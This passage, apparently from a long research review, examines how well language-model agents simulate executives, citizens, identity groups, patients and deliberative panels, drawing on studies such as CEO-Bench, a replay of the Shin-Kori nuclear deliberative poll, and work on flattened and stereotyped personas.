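*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-Bench, which tests models on making decisions from conflicting advice. A simulated chief executive moves money between a company's business units after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who have different priorities and private information. In the version tested, one model handled the four advisers' perspectives and the final decision in a single pass, so there were no separate agents to influence one another.

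In one of the 13 scenarios, a company with about eight months of cash could invest in a growing business unit. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources, while the finance chief warned that a large shift could lead lenders to review their terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, following the marketing chief and overriding the others, which Dai and colleagues call single-adviser capture. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved 7% and 6%. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and received the highest score, 85 out of 100.

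Dai and colleagues found that models more often erred by moving too little money, which they call a "conservative default". This happened in 21 of 65 decisions. They suggest this may be a general effect of training models to follow instructions, but did not compare models with and without that training.

The finding depends heavily on the scoring. CEO-Bench penalises moving too little in a company that needs major change more than it penalises moving too much in one that calls for caution. Dai and colleagues base this preference for boldness on research linking large reallocations to better company performance. The models were cautious by the designers' standard, but no human executives took the test, so it can't show whether the models were more cautious than real executives. Kazinnik and Sinclair's comparison with actual decisions provides some support for the finding, since their simulated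 Federal Reserve raised interest rates in smaller steps than the real committee did in 2022.

Dai and colleagues also report that models which engaged more deeply with the advisers tended to act less decisively. Their average scores offer little support for this, because the two models that scored highest for integrating advice also scored highest for matching boldness to the situation. The overall scores should also be treated with caution, because they are supposed to be the plain average of four component scores, but Gemma's components average 78.3 and its reported total is 73.9. The five models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and each made every decision only once.

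### Simulated groups and the people they copy

A researcher can find out what affects the agents by rerunning a meeting with one change, but needs human data to tell whether the change would affect people in the same way. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected such data in *DEBATE*, where 2,788 people in the United States discussed 107 controversial topics in groups of four. The participants gave a private opinion, wrote posts, chatted with each of the other three members in turn and then gave their private opinion again.

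The researchers then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details, initial opinion and reasons, and let the agents hold the discussion. The agent groups converged much more than the human groups. Fine-tuning three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, including on topics the models had not been trained on. Individual agents' opinions still changed differently from the participants' opinions, so a simulation can end with a realistic amount of disagreement even if the agents who changed their minds don't correspond to the people who did.

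Simulated groups showed the same bias on a problem with a correct answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* replayed 100 human groups, giving each agent the answer that a real participant had started with. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the human groups did. Much of the difference arose because some people never joined the discussion and were counted as keeping their original answers, but a substantial gap remained in groups where everyone took part.

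Agents can also settle on a different side than people would. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) studied a game in which players prefer different outcomes but need to agree. When the minority was better connected than the majority, open models, unlike human players, reached consensus only on the majority's choice. A simulation of a hospital could similarly understate the influence of a small group of senior physicians who talk to every department.

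These comparisons cover strangers in online chats, puzzles and games, not colleagues who depend on one another and meet regularly. They also don't show whether changing the membership of a real committee would have the effects seen in AGORA or ADEPT. To find out whether a lawyer's presence would change an intensive-care nurse's vote, researchers would need to give the same ventilator case to many human committees and randomly assign a lawyer to half of them.

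## A test against national surveys and a real deliberative poll

Jang and colleagues made the most complete comparison so far between simulated and real public deliberation. They first tested whether the citizen agents' opinions matched those of the Korean public. They then had the agents debate, with sealed monologues, which the clinic and electric-car studies lacked. Finally, they used agents to rerun a real deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. They used six models from 2025 and 2026 and did most of the detailed analysis on GPT-6-sol.

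### Korean personas and two national surveys

The personas came from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a published collection of invented citizens. The 640 in the study included four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, one on the environment with 3,008 respondents and one on the low birth rate with 2,800. For each question, Jang and colleagues showed the persona two contrasting answers and asked which was closer to its view. The answers were in random order, without labels or a neutral option.

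| Position | GPT-6-sol agents in favour | People in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growing the economy | 90% | 68% |
| Strengthen penalties before relying on voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Adapt to climate change before switching energy sources | 97% | 70% |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
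| Expand childcare before improving the curriculum | 79% | 58% |
| Give families tax benefits before cash | 11% | 56% |
| Ease housing loans before giving families priority for new homes | 98% | 53% |

The gap between agents and people averaged 31 percentage points by question and 29 points within each demographic group. Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by only 9 points on average. The agents favoured the same side as the public on five of the eight questions, but they greatly exaggerated how much people agreed.

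The agents did no better at reproducing differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. Small real differences are partly noise, but even where the real groups differed by more than five points, the agents matched the direction in 14 of 39 comparisons and reversed it in 19. For example, agents aged 60 and over were the age group least supportive of stronger environmental penalties, at 32%. Among real people, 53% of those aged 60 and over supported them, compared with 49% of those under 30.

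The agents also lost most of the variety among people within the same group. Three of the original environmental questions asked for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. On these questions, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

Because the two-way questions were a simplification, Jang and colleagues also gave the agents the original questionnaires. On the seven questions they could compare, the average gap was 31 points, against 29 with the two-way version. The other five models' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 points on average, and none of these models matched the direction of group differences in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. A smaller test with 256 American personas and five Pew survey questions produced a gap of 33 points. The problem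 is therefore not specific to Korea or to one question format.

### More detail in the persona prompt

Jang's team removed information from the personas in steps to test whether fuller descriptions of each citizen reduce this gap. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 39 when the model was told only that it was a Korean citizen, and 30 when it was also given sex, age, education and region. Adding a full life story to those details left the gap at 31.

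The life stories changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. When agents had only demographic details, 76% preferred renewable energy to recycling technology, but only 12% did when they had life stories. The public was split almost equally. On housing, the model without a persona happened to be close to the public, at 49% compared with the public's 53%, but demographic details moved it to 97%.

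These life stories were invented, so they contained no information about how any respondent thinks. A biography of a real nursing director might contain some. But if adding detail changes an agent's answers, a designer has no reason to assume the new answers are more accurate.

### Rooms of six

Each debate room held six agents, three from each side according to their own survey answers. The debates covered seven of the eight questions, leaving out flexible work because almost no agent had opposed it. Over three rounds, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model, and most GPT-6-sol rooms went from an even split to a clear majority. Someone who read only the transcripts might conclude that the agents had persuaded one another.

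Two controls separated the possible causes. In the re-ask control, the agents answered the same survey three more times without any discussion, to measure how often they change their answers for no reason. GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers and the other models changed between 5% and 30%, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Inconsistent answering can therefore explain some individual changes but not the majorities.

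The sealed monologue added the agent's own speeches but kept everyone else's hidden. The majorities returned, and 39% to 44% of agents changed sides. GPT-6-sol rooms ended with an average of 5.7 out of six agents putting the environment before growth, both when the agents debated and when they heard nobody else. The average difference between the two conditions was reliably less than half an agent per room in five of the six models, but may have been larger in Qwen-3.8-flash. Most of the movement came from agents generating and rereading their own text.

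An average across rooms could hide peer effects that raise the result in one room and lower it in another. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each debate with its own monologue and subtracted the difference between two runs of that monologue. The remaining peer effect was 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol and between 0.18 and 0.59 for the other models. It was clearly above zero in five of the six models.

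The effect was much larger, at 1.2 agents out of six, on environmental penalties, the only question on which the GPT-6-sol agents were divided. On the other questions, the sealed agents usually ended up almost unanimous, which left little for peers to change. The small overall effect may therefore partly reflect the model's strong leanings on those questions. One divided question is not enough to establish whether peers generally matter more when the model has no strong leaning.

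That leaning was strong enough to reverse the view of unanimous groups. When all six agents in GPT-6-luna rooms started out preferring a better curriculum to more childcare, all six ended up preferring childcare. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms ended in similar places whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly split. This resembles the drift towards a default position that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. On five of the seven questions, the real public's opinion lay outside the range of the rooms' final positions.

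### One line that stops agents moving

In all these debates, the prompt left out the position the agent had chosen in the survey. Jang's team then added one line to the agent's first speaking turn, naming the side the agent supported. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero with GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% with the other models. It also fell sharply when the researchers assigned the sides themselves. Asking agents to argue for their side in an opening speech worked about as well as the one-line reminder.

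This control tests whether an agent moves because it has lost track of its starting position. A further experiment traced the effect to the agent's own speeches. No GPT-6-sol agents changed sides after giving an opening speech for their assigned side. When the researchers hid an agent's own speeches from the text it read before the private survey, 47% changed sides. Hiding the speeches of a colleague on the same side made no difference. The agent may be keeping its answers consistent, persuading itself or treating its earlier words as an instruction, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

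Simulations that include assigned preferences in every prompt, as ProMediate does, are probably closer to the restated condition. A simulated nursing director's refusal to give way may show little about how stubborn the real one is. In the clinic study, repeating only the role did not have this effect.

Two model judges compared transcripts from ordinary rooms with transcripts from rooms where a restated position or an opening speech had kept every agent from changing position. A reader could not tell from the quality scores which kind of room had produced a transcript.

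| Measure | Rooms where 47% changed sides | Rooms where nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Appeal to the common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents giving reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

Sealed monologues also scored slightly higher than debates on justification, common good and respect, so an agent can earn full marks for responding to arguments that no other agent has made.

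The debates did produce a wider range of reasons. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 across all three, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. This is useful for surfacing arguments, although an agent that speaks three times can give more reasons even if the other agents' speeches don't influence it.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

The final test used a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced information, bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts, and survey them again. The change between surveys indicates what the public might think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

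In 2017, South Korea used this method to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects, organisers surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 interested in taking part and selected 500. Jung (2017) reports in *The Korea Times* that 59.5% of the 471 panel members voted in the final poll to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it permanently.

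The organisers later released the records of the first survey. Jang and colleagues used them to build 498 agents, each based on a real respondent. As a group, these respondents matched the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

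| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue | After discussion, position restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
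| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across models, and only Claude Haiku's did not differ significantly from the panel's. Information slightly raised the panel's support but lowered it in five of the six models. After discussion, a majority of agents in every model favoured halting construction, whereas the real decision was to resume it. Debate and sealed monologue again gave similar results, at most nine points apart.

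Simply assuming that the panel's first answers would hold would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest debating model missed it by 10.1. Restating each real person's first answer to the agents brought them closer to the panel, but mostly because they took the side they were given. When that side conflicted with the agent's own view after reading the summaries, the agent still ended on the assigned side 88% to 100% of the time.

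The agents were much better at ranking groups here, probably because these prompts named a political party and the earlier personas did not. Where two real groups differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive one in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average, so a planner could have learned which groups favoured the reactors more, but not the level of support in each group.

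#### What the steady percentages leave out

The panel's figures look almost flat because they exclude undecided members, who made up 35.8% of the panel at first and 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. According to Jung, the head of the commission told reporters that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. A realistic simulation would therefore need many individual changes of view that nearly cancel out.

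Jang and colleagues also offered the agents an undecided option. At first, 11% to 67% of agents chose it, depending on the model, and after the debate 0% to 27% did. GPT-4.1-mini came fairly close to the panel at both points, with 37% and 9% undecided, but its decided agents were split differently from the panel.

A survey that offers only a choice between resuming and halting construction also misses views that a government might need to know. Power Magazine, citing *The Korea Herald*, reports that 53.2% of the same panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power. Some members evidently wanted to finish these two reactors and build fewer in future, but agents could not express that combination when given only two options.

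### Who an argument comes from

To find out why peers had so little influence, Jang's team gave every agent one argument against its current view on the reactors and varied only the argument's stated source. They attributed it to the agent's own last turn, an expert or another participant, or gave no source.

With GPT-6-sol, 92.6% of agents changed sides when the argument was labelled as their own, 74.5% when it had no label, 33.5% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18.1% when it was labelled as another participant's. Results varied considerably among the other models, but in all six the participant label produced fewer changes than no label, and in all but Claude Haiku it produced fewer than the expert label. Depending on the model, 81% to 93% of agents followed an argument labelled as their own, even though it contradicted the answer they had just given.

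The expert label also reduced the effect in every model, so the agents may not be discounting peers in particular. They may instead treat unattributed text as established background. The test also does not show that they discount peers more than people do, because no human panel members took it.

Other studies have found that agents are too easily influenced. Kumarappan and Mujoo's models gave way far more often when told that three others agreed, whereas the agents here were given one argument from one participant. In *DEBATE*, Chuang and colleagues found that agents in four-person online discussions moved towards their partners' views more strongly than people did. Part of that movement may be drift towards a moderate default. An agent with an extreme view usually has partners closer to the middle, so if it drifts, it will also appear to follow them. Having the same agents write monologues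 without seeing anyone else's messages would show how much of the movement their partners caused.

### Did the models already know the answer?

When Jang and colleagues asked them directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. If the agents had used this knowledge, they should have ended closer to the panel's result than they did. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with an invented plant called Garam, with the date removed and the nearby places disguised. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away.

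However, the renaming did affect the first survey. Support for resuming fell in five of the six models, and in GPT-6-luna it dropped from 69.5% to 43.2%. Recognising the case may therefore have made some agents' original answers more like the panel's. But the new version also removed local details, which might have changed the answers for reasons unrelated to recognition.

### How much the poll can show

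The simulated session involved far less discussion and information than the real one. Agents spoke three times, in two to four sentences, while the panel spent three days with expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. Jang's team gave the agents only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters, which the team wrote itself, and different summaries might have changed the agents' views differently. Five facts are also very little to go on when reconstructing someone's view of nuclear power. A fuller simulation could do better, but these results give no reason to assume it would.

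The models also ran with reasoning turned off. Reasoning might make their answers more stable, as it did on factual questions in the studies of position bias, or it might make them give their default view more consistently.

The weak effect of peers is harder to judge than the wrong percentages, because nobody ran a sealed monologue on the Korean panel. People also do much of their deliberating alone. Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while receiving information than during the formal discussion. A simulation in which discussion adds little could therefore resemble some real meetings.

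There is also evidence that what people say to each other affects their opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) linked 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups to surveys of the participants. The support people expressed in a group strongly predicted how the group's opinion shifted afterwards, especially when they justified it well. This is a correlation, and groups already leaning one way may both say so and continue in that direction. But it suggests that well-reasoned arguments influence opinion, and a designer could look for this effect in simulated groups too.

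### Other simulated panels

Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. They gave five models the participants' demographic details and asked the survey questions before and after supplying balanced policy briefings. On five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

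None of the models matched the human change. GPT-5.1's agents became 0.50 points more hostile. Those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the human change, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. GPT-5.1's agents did better on policy questions. They moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of those 47 questions, compared with four of the five questions about the other party.

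Wali and Tayyab attribute the errors to stereotypes of partisans that override the information in the briefings. Their own control suggests that simply adding unrelated text and asking again also changes the answers. When they replaced the policy briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, agents from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile towards the other party, more than three times the change in humans.

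Letting the agents see each other's responses reduced GPT-5.1's error from +0.50 to +0.17, but raised Gemini's change from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. The comparison has the same weakness as the Korean one, because the real participants had moderated discussions and sessions with experts, while most of the agents only read a text.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyses 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents discussed questions from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The runs used 11 set-ups from five model families, some with reasoning turned on. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, almost the same as the 2.98 for a European deliberative poll.

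Flechtner also measured whether members' preferences came to fit their reasons, using the Deliberative Reason Index. Each member rates a set of statements about the issue and ranks the policy options. For every pair of members, the index takes the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, and measures the gap between the two:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap).

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.7 and their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.4. A group in which every pair had these correlations would score 0.2. Members can disagree and still score highly if those who differ in their conclusions also differ in their reasons.

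The human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index. The agents gained about 0.03 when their prompt described good deliberation, though the 95% interval just includes zero. Their gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative on contested questions such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. This suggests that simulated discussion is least useful on questions where people's values conflict most.

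The agents also began with about a third of the human groups' diversity and moved slightly apart, while the people moved closer together. But in the main study, the five agents in a group had no personas and mostly ran on the same model at temperature zero, so their similarity is unsurprising and is weak evidence about panels with assigned roles.

In a follow-up more relevant to stakeholder agents, Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their survey answers and turned each group's values into a persona. The agents started with more diversity than real assemblies (27.7 against 18.8) but again showed no gain on the index. They came to agree more on the reasons but hardly more on the policies, whereas among people agreement rose more on the policies. The result is preliminary, as it comes from only 60 discussions on three topics, but it suggests that giving agents different views is not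 enough to make them deliberate as people do.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that began split two to one reached unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often when the agents could debate as when the same agents continued alone. The groups settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) likewise separates changes agents make without peers from those that follow peers' answers, and finds that both matter.

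These results are compatible with the Korean ones. A group split two to one has a majority to follow, whereas most of the Korean rooms began with three agents on each side and their positions unstated. A hospital panel in which four agents openly support a plan and one opposes it may be more like the two-to-one group, so its designer should not assume that the agents have no influence on one another.

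### What carries over to a hospital board

The gaps between the agents and the Korean public matter most when one agent represents many people. An agent meant to represent the nurses of St. Francis has the same problem as an agent built from a citizen's age and region. An agent that plays a particular executive can start from what that executive has said, which is much better information than a demographic profile.

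The controls are easy to reuse. Suppose the MacNamara agent drops its demand for a joint physician–nurse model in 14 of 20 simulated meetings. The hospital could run the same agent 20 more times without giving it the other participants' arguments. If it drops the demand in 13 of those runs, Dr. Mason's arguments probably had little to do with the change, and Mason would have little reason to expect them to work on the real MacNamara. If it drops the demand in only two, the simulated arguments had an effect, although the real MacNamara might still reject them.

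The hospital could also repeat the runs, stating MacNamara's position more firmly in some prompts and less firmly in others, to see whether that one sentence determines the outcome. It could swap the names on two speeches to see whether an objection is less persuasive when it comes from a nurse instead of a physician.

The effects may differ in size on a real board, because the citizens in the Korean poll had one vote each and no budget to trade or staff to answer to. Pressures from budgets and staff could make a real board more or less open to persuasion than a simulated one.

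## Comparisons with individual people: lost variety and stereotypes

Unlike national percentages, comparisons with particular people and groups can show whether a simulated nursing director resembles the real one, and whether ten nurse agents differ from one another as ten nurses do. They also separate three errors. Suppose ten nurses at St. Francis rate a plan on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings average 4, cover the whole scale and do not vary with age. If ten agents' ratings average 6, the average is wrong. If all ten agents answer 4, the average is right but the spread is too small. If the agents match both the average and the spread, but every older agent opposes the plan and every younger one favours it, they show a stereotyped link between identity and opinion.

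If the simulated nurses' average opinion were wrong, the hospital would misjudge how much support the plan has. If their opinions varied too little, it would overlook the nurses most likely to resist. If they reflected a stereotype that older nurses oppose the plan, managers would try to win over older nurses who have no objection.

### Silicon samples and early doubts

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, short first-person descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys. Each description covered up to ten facts, such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and the model then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. They called a simulated population of this kind a silicon sample. Its logic fits in one line:

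P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B).

The survey supplies P(B), the share of people with background B, and the model supplies P(V | B), the chance that someone with that background votes for V. The sample can therefore have the right mix of backgrounds even though people who write on the internet are not representative. The method fails if the model is wrong about how people with a given background vote.

The simulated vote matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. But the descriptions included party and ideology, which nearly determine how most Americans vote. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans and only 53% to 62% among independents, little better than chance. In a dispute over who should train a hospital's staff, nothing predicts a person's position as well as party membership predicts a vote. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the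 model could simulate a specific individual.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. Their measure of similarity is

A = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers and W is how many steps along the scale the average answer must move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a group chooses the first of four answers and half the second, a model that always chooses the first has a W of 0.5 and scores 0.83. A fairly high score can therefore hide the loss of half the group's opinions.

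The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. Every model represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people. One model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback put approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

### Identity groups in free-text answers

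Multiple-choice polls cannot show how a simulated person talks. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, therefore collected answers in people's own words. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities:

- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
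- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorders, people with impaired vision and people with no disability

Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group to which they did not belong. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) were told to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity. Each source supplied 100 answers for each identity and question.

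The questions covered what life is like for the group in America, the person's views on political issues such as immigration, and how the person would judge or rewrite a short message. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and a five-point coding of each answer. For the personas with the most consistent results, the table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were clearly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

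| Persona | Life in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | – | 26 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. For instance, when GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A nurse agent with the same fault might bring up bedside care in a discussion of software contracts. The message-judging tasks did not show this effect, probably because they left little room for personal perspective.

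Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase such as "the Asian person" mostly appears in text about Asian people, which outsiders may have written. This is plausible, but the prompt may also contribute, because it tells the model to adopt someone else's perspective, which is closer to what the imitators did than to what the group's members did.

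One proposed remedy is to replace the identity label with a name that suggests the identity, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man. This often moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, though not when Llama 2 simulated Black men, and it helped less with White identities.

The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered three of the five points on the coding scale. Part of the difference may come from the coding, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, but the models' answers also varied less in wording and meaning. In answers about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, whereas one real participant used both "he" and "they" and described the matter as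 complicated.

A user who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need demographic identities. Wang and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as what harm an app for renting personalities might do. In three of the four models, random personas with details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal produced the widest range of answers. These personas are useful for surfacing arguments because they avoid prompts that assume identity determines what a person thinks. With demographic prompts, GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a White man with "Hey buddy."

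Newer models are better at predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, when given example answers, predicted the direction of group differences correctly 83% and 81% of the time. The Korean citizen agents did so less than half the time. A statistical model that used only demographic data reached 77%, so most of this accuracy is possible without a language model. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) was less encouraging, finding that samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

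### Why variety disappears

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way developers train models to predict text, which they argue rewards the most likely answer. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and a model gives A the probability p. Its average penalty in training is

−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p).

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. A model that predicted text perfectly would therefore keep the minority answer.

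The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is a more likely cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model trained this way gave the same answer in all 200 separate requests. Asked in a single request to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. Santurkar and colleagues also found that OpenAI's small, untuned ada model matched political moderates better than its much larger, tuned text-davinci-003, with scores of 0.82 and 0.71. Safety training is probably not the whole cause, since Wizard Vicuna's training data left out moralising answers and the model still understated the variety within groups.

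A hospital that wants to know how opinion is divided among its nurses may therefore do better to ask a model once for the percentages than to poll 200 simulated nurses. It would still need a survey to check the estimate.

#### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature may turn a model's answers into nonsense before it restores much variety. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives answer A a probability of 99% and answer B 1%, a temperature of 1.4 raises B only to 3.6%. Raising B to 30% would take a temperature of about 5.4. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's answers had already turned into nonsense at 1.4. Only the count of unusual words reached the human level, and it did so because of the nonsense.

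A higher temperature is also limited because the variation it adds is unrelated to differences between the people being simulated. Some nurse agents may oppose a plan as a result, but they won't necessarily be the ones representing nurses who oppose it.

Changing the form of the answer may work better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from Maier and colleagues (2025) that collects free-text answers and matches their meaning to points on a scale. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method reproduced product rankings with about 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys and kept a realistic spread of answers. Opinions about such products are probably easier to simulate than a dispute between colleagues.

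### Matching totals and mismatched individuals

Researchers have found the same loss of variety in decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on management decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set at an auction. Models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions as the human participants. The models mostly reproduced the effects the experiments were designed to test. For example, they set a higher minimum price when there were more bidders, as people did.

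The full distribution of the models' answers often did not match that of people's answers, partly because the models' answers had the wrong spread. This matters little to a researcher piloting an experiment, but a hospital planning its supplies needs to account for the few managers who order far too little, because they cause the shortages. A simulation that reproduces only the average effect can miss those managers.

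Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies. Asking the model to reason step by step improved the match with human data in some experiments and worsened it in others. Adjusting the temperature and related settings helped more consistently, and sometimes made a smaller open model match the data as well as a larger commercial one. Such tuning requires human data to compare against, which a hospital running a simulation instead of a survey would not have.

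*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people in a repeated game on a network of several hundred players. In each round, a player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators earn 7 points each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors get nothing. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

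| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal numbers of neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Fixed, unequal numbers | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Changing, equal numbers | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Changing, unequal numbers | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. The overall levels were similar partly because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose this model, a version of Llama 4, from nine candidates because its overall cooperation was closest to the human level. The individual agents were too similar to one another in three of the four networks, and they responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

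Giving the agents random temperatures did not widen the spread, and three different personas gave similar results. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved some aspects of the match but did not change the remaining agents' decision rules.

The most extreme example of lost variety comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked what care they would seek. Many could consult one of three chatbots. The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients and ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot ten times. In 26 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right care in all ten runs or in none.

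On average they were right 57% of the time. If each run were an independent person with that chance of being right, all ten would agree in only about 0.4% of combinations (0.57¹⁰ + 0.43¹⁰), so ten runs of one simulated patient are very different from ten patients.

The simulated patients were also too successful, naming a relevant medical condition in 61% of cases, compared with less than 35% for people using the same chatbots. Simulated patients and people did badly on different scenarios. People failed partly because they left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. A hospital that tested a new advice line on simulated patients could easily conclude that it worked, even if it would fail real patients.

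### Digital twins and interviews

These agents knew little or nothing about any particular person. A digital twin is an agent built from one individual's answers. Researchers hope the extra information will correct both the average and the spread of simulated responses. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other topics. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

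| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
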